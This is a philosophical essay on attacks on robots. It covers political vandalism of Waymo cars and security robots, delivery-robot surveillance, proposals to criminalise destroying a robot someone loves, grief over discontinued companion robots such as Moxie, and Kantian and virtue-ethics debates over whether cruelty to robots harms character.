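Some people who attack robots might accept that they are violating the owner's rights and say that this is their aim. *Robot Vandalism* (2026), a paper from a conference on human–robot interaction, criticises researchers for usually treating such attacks as senseless or immoral and trying to prevent them by redesigning the robots or educating the public. It draws on sociological theories of vandalism to argue that some attacks are political, meaning that the attackers express a view or pursue an aim in a wider social conflict. Its three cases are the burning of Waymo cars in Los Angeles in 2025, the vandalism of a Knightscope K5 security robot in San Francisco in 2017, and the destruction of hitchBOT.

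The political reading fits some of these cases better than others. The Waymo cars burned during protests against immigration raids, so the setting was plainly political, although some people in a crowd may set fires for excitement. An animal charity had used a K5, a wheeled robot with cameras, to patrol the pavements around its building. The homeless people who camped there had an obvious reason to resent it.

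There is little evidence of why hitchBOT was attacked. Nobody explained the attack, and the robot's makers, quoted in Real Life, saw it as "kind of a random act". HitchBOT was not guarding anything or doing a job that someone in Philadelphia might have wanted. A scholar can interpret it as a symbol of robots entering ordinary life, but an attack counts as protest only if the attacker meant it as one. Even a politically loaded target does not guarantee a political motive. The San Francisco man whom prosecutors charged over the Waymo taxis allegedly "yelled incoherently".

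Pendergrast makes the general case for breaking robots. In her view, today's robots are not conscious and serve their owners. A company that gives a machine big eyes or a friendly voice encourages people to feel for it as a fellow being, and so uses their sympathy to protect the company's property. Marty, a robot that patrols supermarket aisles, has enormous googly eyes, for example. Pendergrast wants people to ask whom a robot serves and to be prepared to destroy it if it threatens them.

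Pendergrast's model is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. She cites the historian Eric Hobsbawm's phrase "collective action by riot" for attacks meant to force employers to make concessions on wages or conditions. Other workers wrecked machines that were about to destroy their trade. On this account, they understood who would gain from the machinery and did not hate it out of ignorance.

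If Pendergrast is right that a robot is only someone's tool, nobody needs to worry about the robot itself, but its owner can still complain about the damage. Even if the damage was justified, the person who caused it can still owe the owner compensation. In Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Most people think that this is permissible and that the hiker should pay for the furniture afterwards.

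The protester usually has a weaker justification than the hiker. The hiker has no other way to survive, and burning the furniture directly achieves that aim. Someone who sets fire to a driverless taxi during a protest has other ways of objecting, puts bystanders at risk and may bring about only an insurance claim. A defender of the protest would have to show that the company was responsible for the grievance, that milder methods had failed and that the damage had some chance of helping. Striking weavers who broke their own employer's frames might have met those conditions, but whoever broke hitchBOT did not, because the researchers who owned it had done nothing to people in Philadelphia.

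Marvin's protest makes the comparison harder for those who smash delivery robots. She worried about lost jobs, as the Luddites did, and she maintains that her protests are protected free speech, according to Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026). She acted openly and broke nothing, and the national press reported her argument. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) calls it a peaceful stand. Defenders of sabotage can fairly point out that police arrested her anyway. But her case shows that a person can make the same point about robots and work without destroying a $10,000 machine.

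### Robots that record people

A robot that films people gives them a more direct grievance than one that replaces a courier. If it has no interests, it has no claim of its own to be left alone, and the question is whether the filming weakens its owner's claim. Sparrow seems sympathetic to the idea that it does. He suggests that hostility towards robots in shared spaces may be a sign of a healthy democracy, as governments and companies use them to spy on people. He ends his essay by half-jokingly proposing to give police and military robots in public streets "the boot".

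Delivery robots need cameras to find their way, and passers-by cannot tell what happens to the footage. In 2023 two people tried to steal a Serve Robotics robot in Los Angeles. Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA* reports that the company gave footage to the police, some of it without waiting for a subpoena, and that the footage helped to convict them. Serve says it does not use its robots for surveillance. A company can more easily defend filming the attempted theft of its own robot than filming a street for the police, but the same cameras can do both.

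In October 2026, two Chicago residents filed lawsuits alleging that robots from Serve and Coco Robotics had scanned customers' faces and hands without consent. Neely (2026), in *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras*, notes that both companies deny the allegation and say the data are for navigation. One Philadelphian called the Uber Eats robots "police surveillance bots", but The Philadelphia Inquirer found no proof that the city's robots work with local police.

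If a stranger hid a camera in someone's bedroom, hardly anyone would blame the victim for smashing it. The stranger had no right to put it there, and smashing it might be the quickest way to stop the intrusion. A delivery robot on a pavement is different because the company may have permission to run it, and the passer-by is guessing what it records. If the company is unlawfully collecting data on people's faces, its claim as owner weakens, because owners have no right to use their property to wrong others. Even then, breaking one robot does not delete footage it has already sent elsewhere or stop the rest of the fleet. A lawsuit could stop the whole practice, and Illinois allows individuals to sue over the collection of their biometric data.

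People whose government uses robots to track its opponents may have no legal way to object, and disabling one of those robots could protect someone from arrest. The case for damaging the robot is then much closer to that of the hiker in the blizzard, and a government that uses it to persecute people has little standing to demand payment for a replacement.

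## When someone is attached to the robot

An owner's legal claim often depends on the robot's market value, and a robot that someone has lived with for decades may have none. Kamil Mamak, a scholar of criminal law, uses an invented case to argue that property law therefore misses the most serious wrong in some attacks.

### Inga and Otto

Inga has lived with a robot called Otto for forty years. She eats with him, talks to him, has sex with him and often tells him that she loves him, although she knows he has no inner life. Her friends treat him as her partner and give him presents. One day a guest starts kicking Otto, ignores Inga's screams and destroys him so thoroughly that nobody can rebuild him or recover his data. Inga calls the police, who conclude that no crime has taken place because a forty-year-old robot is scrap metal.

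Mamak finds this unacceptable. In his view the guest attacked a relationship, so a charge of property damage would misdescribe the act even if Otto had been expensive. Property law also has practical faults. Some countries, including Poland, do not treat damage below a certain value as a crime, and a robot loses value every year while its owner may be growing fonder of it. The legal owner usually decides whether to complain, and that owner might be a leasing company with no interest in the matter.

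Mamak therefore proposes a new crime of destroying a robot that is someone's "domestic partner". Poland's Supreme Court uses this term for couples who share a household and have emotional and physical ties, whether or not they are married. Only the bereaved person could ask for a prosecution, and the attacker would have to know about the relationship. A burglar who smashed Otto without knowing about the relationship with Inga would be guilty of property damage at most.

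According to Mamak, criminal law already protects people's relationships with things that have no inner life. In Poland it is a crime to offend believers by publicly profaning an object of worship, and the court does not have to decide whether God exists. Poland's code of minor offences also makes it an offence to destroy an object with sentimental value, such as the only photograph of someone's grandparents. This second law weakens his story a little, because a Polish court might already be able to fine the guest under it. The remaining questions would be whether a fine is enough and whether the act should be called a crime.

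The wrong that Mamak describes is done to Inga and gives Otto no moral status. He compares three pots of similar shape: one from a supermarket, one made of gold and diamonds, and one from the Ming dynasty. The law may protect the precious pots more strictly, but people have no obligations to any of them. Otto's special protection would end when Inga died. Mamak's position differs from the relational view, on which people's relationships with a robot can give the robot itself moral status.

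His proposal would exclude most attachments people have to robots today. A nursing-home resident may hold a PARO every day, and a child may sleep next to a Pleo, but neither has a domestic partnership with a robot.

### Sweeney's objections

In a 2023 reply to Mamak, Sweeney accepts that losing Otto could hurt Inga as much as losing a human partner, whether or not philosophers would call Inga's feeling love. But Sweeney denies that someone's love for a thing is a reason for the criminal law to protect it.

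Suppose that Inga has no robot and has devoted her life to writing what she considers a masterpiece, giving up children and serious relationships for it. Tristan, who dislikes her, destroys the manuscript to hurt her, and she falls into a long depression. Sweeney calls this despicable, but she does not think that Inga's love made the manuscript deserve special protection, and she asks why love should make a robot deserve it.

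The case supports treating robots and manuscripts alike, but it leaves open how much protection the law should give them. Someone who thinks the law undervalues Otto may decide that it undervalues the manuscript too. Legislators could make it a crime to destroy any object knowing that its loss will devastate someone. Such a law would cover Otto, the manuscript and a family's last photograph of a dead child, with no special rule for robots. Courts would find it harder to judge devastation than to look up a price, but the offender's knowledge would sometimes be hard to deny, as when a guest keeps kicking Otto while Inga screams.

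Mamak singles out robots because, he says, people respond to them as more than machines, and love for them may become common enough to matter socially. That may give legislators a reason to deal with robots soon, but it does not make Inga's loss worse than the writer's.

Sweeney also considers the reply that Otto was Inga's partner, not just an object she loved, and that people may put their partners first. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought it absurd to expect a man who can save only his wife or a stranger to treat them equally. Sweeney answers with the case of Tiên, who has a low opinion of people and whose dog, Bo, has been her closest companion for ten years. A wave sweeps Bo and a small child into the sea, and Tiên probably has time to save only one. Sweeney thinks Tiên must save the child, even if she knows that the child has no living relatives and that nobody loves it.

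Sweeney concludes from this that love can justify favoring one being over another only when both have the same moral standing. A father may save his own child before another child, and Inga may save Otto before another robot, but loving a dog doesn't justify saving it before a child.

Most people will agree about the child, but the guest did not have to choose between Otto and anyone else, and he could have stopped kicking without giving anything up. Mamak never claims that Otto has any moral standing, so he can accept what Sweeney says about rescues. Outside emergencies, love also seems to matter even when moral status is unequal. Few people would blame Tiên for paying for an operation on Bo with money that could have gone to a children's charity, even though the children have higher moral status than the dog, as in the sea rescue.

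Sweeney also objects that protecting only beloved robots would be unfair to the others, which people could mistreat because nobody loved them. Nobody would accept such a rule for humans or animals, and unloved people and animals may even need more protection, because they have no one to stand up for them. She worries that if a robot's legal protection depends on being loved, lawyers will extend the idea to people and pets by analogy.

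An unloved child would suffer under such a rule, but on the usual view an unloved robot would not. Similarly, a law that protects family photographs is not unfair to photographs from a catalogue. Mamak can also answer the worry about analogy, because the law already protects people for their own sake, so they do not need a rule based on love. The remaining unfairness is between owners. The crime Mamak proposes would protect Inga but not the woman with the manuscript or a widower who thinks of his robot as a friend, whereas a general offence would treat all three alike.

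### Grief that other people dismiss

Although Sweeney opposes a special law, she thinks other people should take Inga's loss seriously. In another version of the story, an accident damages Otto beyond repair. Tristan, now Inga's friend, cannot see why she is so upset about a robot and wonders whether to buy her a new one. His reaction makes her loss harder to bear, even though he did not cause it.

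Kenneth Doka, who studies bereavement, calls this disenfranchised grief. It occurs when someone suffers a significant loss and other people do not acknowledge it, mourn it publicly or accept that the person has a right to grieve. Sweeney's examples include gay people whose partners have died. In the film *A Single Man*, set in the 1960s, George hears of his partner's death from a cousin because the partner's parents do not tell him.

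The closest evidence comes from people whose pets have died. Sweeney cites a 2021 review of qualitative studies by Cleary and colleagues, in which owners struggled with overwhelming grief while other people disapproved, and some hid their feelings. Owners who reported disenfranchised grief had more symptoms of anxiety and depression and found it harder to function. Disapproval may not have caused these symptoms, since people who are already depressed may feel less supported. A dog can also be frightened or in pain when it dies. Sweeney grants that Inga might take some comfort from knowing Otto felt nothing, but people whose relatives die painlessly still need support.

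The comparison with pets is about the grieving person, so it does not depend on whether Otto was like a dog. A friend can comfort Inga without believing that Otto was alive.

It is unclear how many people have anything like Inga's bond with a robot. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) criticizes researchers for often calling people "attached" to a robot because they like it, trust it or spend time with it. In developmental psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person seeks out for comfort when distressed and relies on as a secure base from which to explore. Khan and Blagrove agree with an earlier review that no current relationship with a robot meets this definition. They also define a different kind of tie, an affective social bond. To show that one exists, researchers would need evidence that a person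 prefers a particular robot to an available alternative and that this robot affects the person's emotional and bodily state.

Tristan's idea of buying a new robot is a rough test of that preference. If Inga would be equally happy with the replacement, she has lost a useful machine, but if she would refuse it, she has lost Otto in particular. People can miss a robot badly without meeting either of Khan and Blagrove's definitions. Anyone judging an attack should therefore ask what the person lost, and be cautious about general claims that people bond with robots as they do with each other.

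### Funerals for AIBO and the end of Moxie

Some people who lose a robot can mourn it in public. Buddhist temples in Japan have hosted mourning ceremonies for AIBO dogs since January 2015, according to *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026). The fourteenth was on 11 December 2025, when the organiser moved the event to Unmonji, a temple in Matsuyama. These services provide the public acknowledgement that is missing in disenfranchised grief. They do not show that owners think the dogs had feelings, since Japanese temples also hold services for worn-out needles and old dolls.

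Moxie was a 15-inch robot with an animated face, made for children aged five to ten. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the $799 robots would probably stop working within days and that the company could not offer refunds.

Parents posted videos of their children crying as they said goodbye to their Moxie robots. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes an owner named Heather who asked her Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after Embodied turned it off. Moxie replied that this would be nice because they could go on chatting, although it needed the company's servers to hold a conversation.

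The OpenMoxie project lets owners run Moxie from a computer at home. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told owners to install an update before its servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest. It offered no customer support and referred them to a Reddit group and a TikTok video. It also said it was still looking for a long-term "home" for Moxie but had no news. *What Happens When Robots Die?* (Aaron, 2025) reports that the servers closed on 30 January. OpenMoxie preserved features such as daily missions and reading activities, but many owners may have missed the update. Aaron wants robot makers to leave their source code with a third party, who would give customers access if the company failed.

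Parents can reasonably complain about Embodied's lack of planning, even if the closure was unavoidable. The company chose to make a children's companion that depended on its servers, and it released a substitute for them only after announcing the closure and facing a backlash. However, it could not keep paying for the servers without money, and it did not intend to hurt anyone, unlike an attacker who kicks a robot in front of the person who loves it.

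Yang and colleagues asked adults whether the service should have to continue. Respondents were almost evenly split, and many were unsure. Supporters suggested a monthly fee or a government purchase of the company. Opponents asked who would pay once the company was bankrupt. Some thought the children's dependence was unhealthy, and others thought children have to learn to cope with loss. The researchers did not question the affected families, so the survey shows what the public thinks about responsibility but not how the children fared.

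### What the body adds to the loss

The closure could end a child's relationship with Moxie while leaving the robot's body intact. People can also grieve for a companion that never had a body. Participants in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) expected to mourn an AI companion more than any other technology, and expected to mourn only a pet more. These were predictions, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* describes real losses. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, its users organised digital funerals.

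Damage to a robot's body is thus a poor measure of what an attached person has lost, which could make Mamak's proposed crime hard to apply. The crime requires irreversible destruction, so a court would have to decide whether erasing Otto's memories qualifies.

The body still matters to many owners. Inga could talk to a copy of Otto on a screen, but she could not hold it. Ru suggests that the body's importance to a robot's identity may depend on the robot's role in its owner's life. If so, a child who mainly talked to Moxie might accept a new body more easily than Inga would. Participants in *Robots that Evolve with Us* (2025), which explored robots built from replaceable parts, said that attachment would make them more willing to repair a robot than to replace it. One of them, a 73-year-old woman, wanted to repair her current robot to "keep continuity and expectations". These repairs were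 imagined, and people may choose differently when they have to pay for a real one.

Owners may also value the body as a keepsake. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study of 19 families with reading robots, in which 18 families kept the robot after their children had outgrown it. They kept charging it and displayed it in places that meant something to them. Someone who smashed the Moxie on Heather's shelf would therefore harm her, even if she could no longer talk to it.

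However, an intact body might make a loss harder to accept. *"Death" of a Chatbot* draws on about 800 Reddit posts about companions that users had lost or given up. Users who thought they could get their companion back tended to get stuck trying to fix it, which fits what psychologists call ambiguous loss, a loss without a clear ending. Those who thought the loss was final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. The owner of a Moxie that only needs a server might therefore keep hoping, while Otto's owner would not after seeing the wreckage. This is a guess, since the posts were about chatbots, and it would not excuse the guest.

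### Hate crimes and robot love

In Sweeney's final version of the story, Tristan understands how much Otto means to Inga and is angry about it. He thinks romantic love belongs between humans and that Inga spoils it by using the word "love" for a robot, so he destroys Otto. Sweeney argues that this act could one day be a hate crime. In the United Kingdom, a hate crime is an offence that the victim or anyone else believes was motivated by hostility or prejudice towards certain characteristics, including race, religion and sexual orientation.

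Sweeney's proposal would apply only if society recognised people who love robots as a minority needing protection and the attacker acted out of prejudice against them. She thinks such prejudice is likely, given how people have treated same-sex and interracial couples. The victim would be Inga, and Otto would not need any rights. Sweeney adds that the same protection could make it a crime to use "robot lover" as a slur or to run a website encouraging hatred of people who love robots.

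This proposal avoids the objections she raised against Mamak's, because it depends on the attacker's motive rather than on how much Inga loved Otto. But it covers fewer cases. The guest in Mamak's story simply starts to misbehave. If he was drunk rather than prejudiced, Inga has lost just as much but is not the victim of a hate crime. The British definition also requires an underlying offence. In a country where Otto was worth too little for his destruction to be a crime, a hateful motive would not make it one. Sweeney acknowledges that existing laws might need to change and that some countries have no hate crime laws at all.

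Critics may also feel that comparing robot owners with people who have faced prison or death because of whom they loved trivialises that history. Sweeney can reply that she is describing a possible future, in which the label would apply only if robot owners became targets. Criminalising the slur is harder to defend. Some people in the Moxie survey called the children's bond with the robot unhealthy, and people should be free to say the same about adults' bonds with robots, even rudely.

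Oravec (2023), in *Rage against robots*, applies the idea of hate crime to hostility towards robots themselves. She recommends using the term in public discussion and some future laws, and using "hate incident" for attacks that are not specific crimes. She suggests that attackers may see a robot as an intelligent outsider, as the property of an organisation they dislike or as a threat to their jobs. Smearing faeces on a robot might be a hate incident, while attaching a sticker might not be, depending on the message. Oravec hopes these labels will help people distinguish hostile attacks from accidents and from self-defence against malfunctioning robots. She concedes that it is often hard to tell whether hatred was the motive, and that there are no figures on how common attacks on robots are.

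One reason to treat hate crimes as especially serious is that they frighten other members of the victim's group, but an attack on a delivery robot does not frighten other robots. Sweeney's proposal concerns acts with a human victim, while Oravec's may cover acts that harm no one except the robot's owner. Oravec's proposal could also encourage the police to treat anger about lost jobs as bigotry. Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor who blocked delivery robots in Philadelphia, was worried about people's work, and calling her protest a hate incident would misrepresent it. Researchers who want to prevent attacks need to know why people commit them, but they can ask about anger, fear or boredom without calling the attacks hate crimes.

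## What damaging a robot does to the person, and what it shows

Suppose someone smashes their own robot in private, and nobody else loses property or a companion. People who still object are usually concerned about the attacker, and they often fail to separate two claims. The causal claim is that attacking robots makes people crueller to humans or animals. The expressive claim is that enjoying such an attack shows a bad character, whatever the person does later.

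Damaging a robot could make a person crueller (the causal claim) or show what the person is already like (the expressive claim), and either claim can be true without the other. A man who is already as cruel as he will ever be cannot get worse by tormenting a robot, but the way he does it may show what he is like. A five-year-old who kicks a robot to see it wobble is probably just curious, yet she might pick up a habit. Supporting the causal claim requires evidence about later behaviour, while supporting the expressive claim requires an account of what the person was doing and enjoying at the time.

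### Kant's dog

Kant held that people have duties only to rational beings, so a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does the dog no wrong. But he thought the man damages his own humanity, because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Animals show pain much as people do, and a man who learns to ignore a dog's cries may become less responsive to human ones.

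Darling extends this reasoning to robots that behave like animals or people, citing laws in many American states that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. David Levy, who has written on love between humans and robots, worries more about the example adults set. If children see their parents scream at a robot or hit it, he argues, they may conclude that people can be treated the same way. The technology ethicist Blay Whitby, who in 2008 called for action on the abuse of artificial agents, compared the question to the dispute about violent video games.

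In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery sets out the reasoning in three steps. He calls robots "sentient-like" if they look and behave as if they could feel.

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. Therefore, people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

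Some philosophers object that this argument protects robots only for the sake of humans. Flattery replies that anyone who uses the argument already assumes that robots feel nothing, so there is nobody else to protect. The reply is fair, but the argument still depends entirely on the claim that mistreating robots changes how people treat humans. Flattery knows of no study that shows this.

### Sweeney's doubts

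In a 2022 article, Sweeney argues that the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people gives Darling's argument little support. People who hurt animals may also be more likely to hurt people, but a short temper or a lack of empathy could cause both. Flattery accepts that researchers have not established the direction of causation. He adds that even if a trait such as low empathy causes both kinds of abuse, regularly abusing animals might strengthen it. That is plausible but speculative, and applying it to robots also requires assuming that abusing a robot affects a person in the same way as abusing an animal.

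Sweeney also points out that people think a dog yelps because it is in pain, but don't think this of a robot. Children who see their parents hit a crashing laptop do not usually decide that hitting people is acceptable. They would draw that conclusion from seeing someone hit a robot only if they classed robots with living things, and Sweeney thinks robots are better understood as machines with imagined characters.

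Flattery argues that beliefs matter less than Sweeney supposes, because people react to how a thing behaves before they consider what it is. Some viewers of the Boston Dynamics videos were angry even though they knew the robot dog could not suffer. Flattery thinks that if people keep overriding such reactions, they may weaken the reactions they need when dealing with one another.

The evidence shows that a robot's whimper can upset people who know it means nothing, but not that overriding this reaction weakens their reaction to a person. Nurses who give injections to crying children learn to carry on, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them cruel at home. But a nurse has a good reason to carry on, and someone who smashes robots for fun has none, so nurses may be a poor guide to what such a person learns.

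### Violent games and violent sports

Researchers have studied violent games far more than violence towards robots. After several American school shootings in the 1990s, newspapers and politicians blamed shooting games. Sweeney observes that many of the killers had also been depressed or isolated at school, and that reporters said little about this. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) writes that some people find it obvious that violent media make people more violent, while others see little or no evidence for it.

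Studies that follow young people over time suggest that any effect of violent games on aggression is small. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 such studies, with more than 17,000 participants. After adjusting for initial aggression and other differences between participants, they found that young people who played violent games one standard deviation more than average were later about 0.08 standard deviations more physically aggressive. In 2020 Aaron Drummond and colleagues pooled 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people, and found a correlation of 0.059, which means violent games account for about a third of one percent of the variation in aggression. In the studies that best followed good research practice, the correlation was 0.012, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

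Flattery cites a 2020 American Psychological Association resolution that links violent games to more aggression and less empathy. He accepts that nobody has shown conclusively that the games cause real-world violence, but points out that no ethics committee would approve an experiment to see whether players assault someone. Even so, surveys that follow players for years should detect a large effect on ordinary fights, and they have not found one.

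Sweeney also suggests that games do some good, because teenagers who play them tend to be closer to their families and have better mental health. By her own standard, this too is only a correlation, since happy teenagers may have more time and more friends to play with.

She also compares attacks on robots with boxing and rugby, in which crowds admire violence that injures people. In her account, sports and games harm only people who have agreed to take part, and they keep the violence within a limited setting. She suggests that smashing robots might likewise let people release aggression safely, but she offers no evidence that it would.

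The comparison with sport is weaker than the one with games. A boxer fights a willing opponent who hits back, and stops at the bell. If boxing does not make boxers cruel, that may be because it teaches them when to stop. Someone who beats a robot while it begs is instead acting out an attack on an unwilling victim and practising ignoring a plea.

### Kicking a robot and pressing a button

One defence of shooting games does not work well for robots. Marcus Schulzke, whom Sweeney quotes, denies that these games train killers, because using a controller is nothing like firing a gun. Likewise, an expert at Guitar Hero, in which players press buttons on a plastic guitar, will learn the real instrument no faster than a beginner. Sweeney concedes that a robot's body makes a difference, since kicking or tripping a robot involves much the same movements as kicking or tripping a person.

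Sweeney answers that attacking a robot still feels different from attacking a human. She imagines a student who learns self-defence by fighting a robot that weighs as much as a human. When the student first faces a human opponent, the soft flesh, sweat and warmth will be new, and she thinks fighting the robot is more like fighting a standard lamp than a human. The student also knows that the human can feel pain. In her view, someone who enjoys destroying their robot is no more emotionally prepared to hurt a living thing than anyone else. She would be more afraid of a person who kills an insect without thinking.

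The point about flesh and sweat barely supports her case. Boxers train on punchbags, which don't sweat either, and manufacturers could give robots warm, soft skin, as Sweeney acknowledges. But technique hardly matters, because most adults already know how to kick someone and are just reluctant to do it.

It is harder to tell whether robots can wear down that reluctance, and "entirely different" overstates what is known. Cushman and colleagues found signs of stress before pretend attacks, and some of Riddoch and Cross's participants likened hitting Pepper to hitting a child, so attacking a lifelike object seems to provoke some of the same reluctance as attacking a living thing. Sweeney is right that nobody has shown that overcoming this reluctance with a robot makes it easier to overcome with a person. So far, a robot's body only makes that effect more plausible than it is for games.

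Sparrow has also suggested that an attack on a robot can encourage attacks on people only if it represents an attack on a person. If so, beating a humanoid should be riskier than tipping over a delivery robot on wheels. Flattery doubts that people need to have a human victim in mind, since they react to robots without consciously thinking of one. His examples again concern immediate reactions, so they cannot show which attacks would change later behaviour.

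### Looking for carry-over

Alexis Hiniker and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing directly whether habits learned with machines carry over to people, though the habit they studied was harmless. They had talking computer characters teach children aged five to ten to say "bungo" when they wanted the character to speak faster. Most of the children later tried the word on their parents, usually as a joke about acting like a robot. When a researcher spoke slowly to them, the children rarely used it and often waited patiently. Sweeney cites this study as a sign that children keep their behavior toward machines separate from their behavior toward people. The children did use the word with their parents, but they seem to have known that it was out of place. Learning an odd word is also very different from learning to hit, and the characters had no bodies that the children could have hit.

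Children do attack robots without encouragement. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had seriously mistreated a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Most had done it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed it, and about half thought the robot could perceive what they were doing. Sweeney's argument depends on attackers knowing that the robot feels nothing, so it may not apply to that half. The interviews do not show whether the children were rougher with other children afterwards.

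In a 2019 article, Simon Coghlan and colleagues conclude that there is some reason to think robot animals could make people, especially children, kinder or crueller, particularly towards real animals. In *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, published in The Conversation, Waycott, Barbosa Neves and Coghlan imagine a robot that staggers when attacked, tries to flee and asks bystanders for help. They suggest that such a robot could prompt more pity or cruelty than fictional characters do. Animals may be at particular risk because the law protects them so little. The possible effect on children who grow up with robot pets is worth studying but has not yet been established.

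Sparrow points out that roboticists cannot easily dismiss the worry, because many of them want robots to teach children. That works only if what children learn from a robot changes what they do elsewhere. If a robot dog can teach a child to look after a real dog, it can presumably teach bad habits too.

Researchers could test whether smashing robots reduces adults' aversion to violence without letting them hurt anyone. They could ask one group to smash a cheap pleading robot every week for two months and another group to smash old printers. Before and after, they could measure everyone's stress during a pretend attack on a person, as Cushman and colleagues did. If stress fell further in the robot group, that would be the first good evidence that smashing robots has this effect.

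### What an attack expresses

Sparrow thinks the dispute about media effects may never end, so he looks for an objection that does not depend on its outcome. He describes a man with a robot dog that flinches, cowers and cries out. The man beats it with growing rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. He owns the robot and bought it for this purpose. Sparrow finds it hard not to think the man has done something reprehensible. In another example, a man is gentle with his white robot butler but swears at the black one and beats it. In his Monash Lens essay, Sparrow adds the case of a person who finds their ex laughing with glee while beating a robot made in that person's image.

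Sparrow explains these judgements through virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that asks what kind of person would act in a certain way. In this tradition, cruelty is partly a matter of what someone feels and fantasises about, so Sparrow argues that "viciousness towards robots is real viciousness". On this view, a man who enjoys "torturing" a robot is already showing cruelty, even if he never harms an animal.

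The butler and the ex are his most convincing examples because each involves contempt for real people. The man who beats only the black robot shows what he thinks of black people, and the robot merely gives him an opportunity to show it. The robot dog is a harder case because its owner might have nothing against dogs. He might enjoy the noise of breaking plastic, or find the robot's stagger funny, as children do when they fling a video game skateboarder at a wall.

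If a man who damages a robot would have been just as happy with a silent one, he probably enjoys breaking things. If he chose the model that cries, and turned up its volume, the crying is apparently part of what he wants. He can still say that he knows the pain is pretend, but he is then enjoying pretend suffering, which is what Sparrow objects to.

Sparrow accepts that his view applies beyond robots, and he writes that "enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical". Most people who like crime dramas enjoy the puzzle or the suspense and want the murderer caught, but Sparrow's claim, taken literally, would condemn them too. The crowd at a robot boxing match can likewise admire a kick without wishing pain on anyone, so their enjoyment need not be unethical either.

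Even where the expressive claim applies, it gives people a reason to think badly of the man with the bat without showing that he has wronged anyone. If the robot resembles his ex, the ex could reasonably feel insulted on learning about the beating. If it resembles nobody in particular, people can criticize only his character, as they could with a man who regularly daydreams about torture.

### Why kindness seems to earn no credit

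Sparrow condemns a man who is cruel to a robot dog, but he feels no urge to praise someone who pats one every day, takes it for walks and speaks to it gently. He finds this odd, because if cruelty to a robot is real cruelty, we would expect kindness to a robot to be real kindness.

Sparrow's explanation rests partly on how people judge acts that fail. They judge an attempted murder nearly as harshly as a murder, even when the attempt was hopeless. But they give much less credit for a hopeless attempt to help someone than for a successful one, because incompetence makes them doubt that the helper cared. Cruelty and kindness to a robot are both bound to fail, and Sparrow thinks this undermines the kindness more.

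The comparison with attempted murder does not fit a person who knows that the robot feels nothing, because that person is not trying to hurt anyone. It would fit the children who thought the robot could perceive their attacks, or an adult who hoped that it could. The case against anyone else has to rest on what they enjoy.

Sparrow's main explanation relies on practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what is good and how to achieve it. Virtue requires this understanding but vice does not, since a foolish person can be thoroughly cruel. A wise person would know that a robot cannot benefit from kindness. Sparrow allows two exceptions. Someone who winces when a stranger kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs, and someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal may be showing real kindness.

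The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh disputes this asymmetry in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021). One of his objections is that vice takes practical wisdom too, because a person who sets out to damage a robot has to know where it is vulnerable. Sparrow could reply that this knowledge is a skill, and that by practical wisdom Aristotle meant an understanding of how to live well. Coeckelbergh also asks how much illusion it takes to prevent virtue. That is a better question, because a carer who strokes a resident's PARO to please the resident is being kind to the resident, and need not be under any illusion about the robot.

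Sparrow wrote that he had not yet been able to test how many people share his intuition. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested this with 146 American adults in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. Each participant read four short stories about a person's treatment of a robot. The stories came in ten levels of moral acceptability, and each participant saw only one level. Participants rated the person's courage, justice, prudence and temperance from 1 to 10.

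The virtue ratings averaged about 3.1 at the worst level and 7.9 at the best, so blame and praise were almost equally far from the midpoint of 5.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that people praised kindness to robots as much as they condemned cruelty, because the curve that best fitted the ratings was a cubic, which they describe as symmetrical. Every cubic curve is symmetrical around some point, but that point need not be the middle of the scale, so the cubic fit is weak evidence that praise and blame were equal. The courage ratings provide better evidence. Sparrow's view predicts a curve with a single bend, but allowing for one raised the share of variation explained only from 48.9 percent, with a straight line, to 49.2 percent.

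The experiment's measure of permissibility was also weak. Wang and colleagues combined three questions about each act, but the answers had a reliability of 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. No survey could refute Sparrow, because he is defending a view about how people should judge, but this one does suggest that he cannot rely on most people sharing his starting point.

### The habit of being obeyed

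Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue in *Sympathy for Dolores* that abusing a robot both expresses a person's vices and strengthens them. To explain why this applies to social robots and not to cars or printers, they use recognition theory, which holds that people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others acknowledge them. Unlike a car, a social robot seems to recognise its owner and respond to them as a person, usually in the role of a servant.

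Cappuccio and colleagues think the main danger is a sense of entitlement. A robot that never questions an order gives its owner authority that requires no wisdom or responsibility. Owners may come to expect the same obedience from people. Knowing that the robot feels nothing might make this worse, because it removes the guilt that a human servant could arouse. They admit that evidence for this process is sparse.

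If they are right, smashing a robot once in a rage may be less of a risk than giving orders to a flawless robot servant for ten years, because the owner practises being a master every day, even when the orders are polite.

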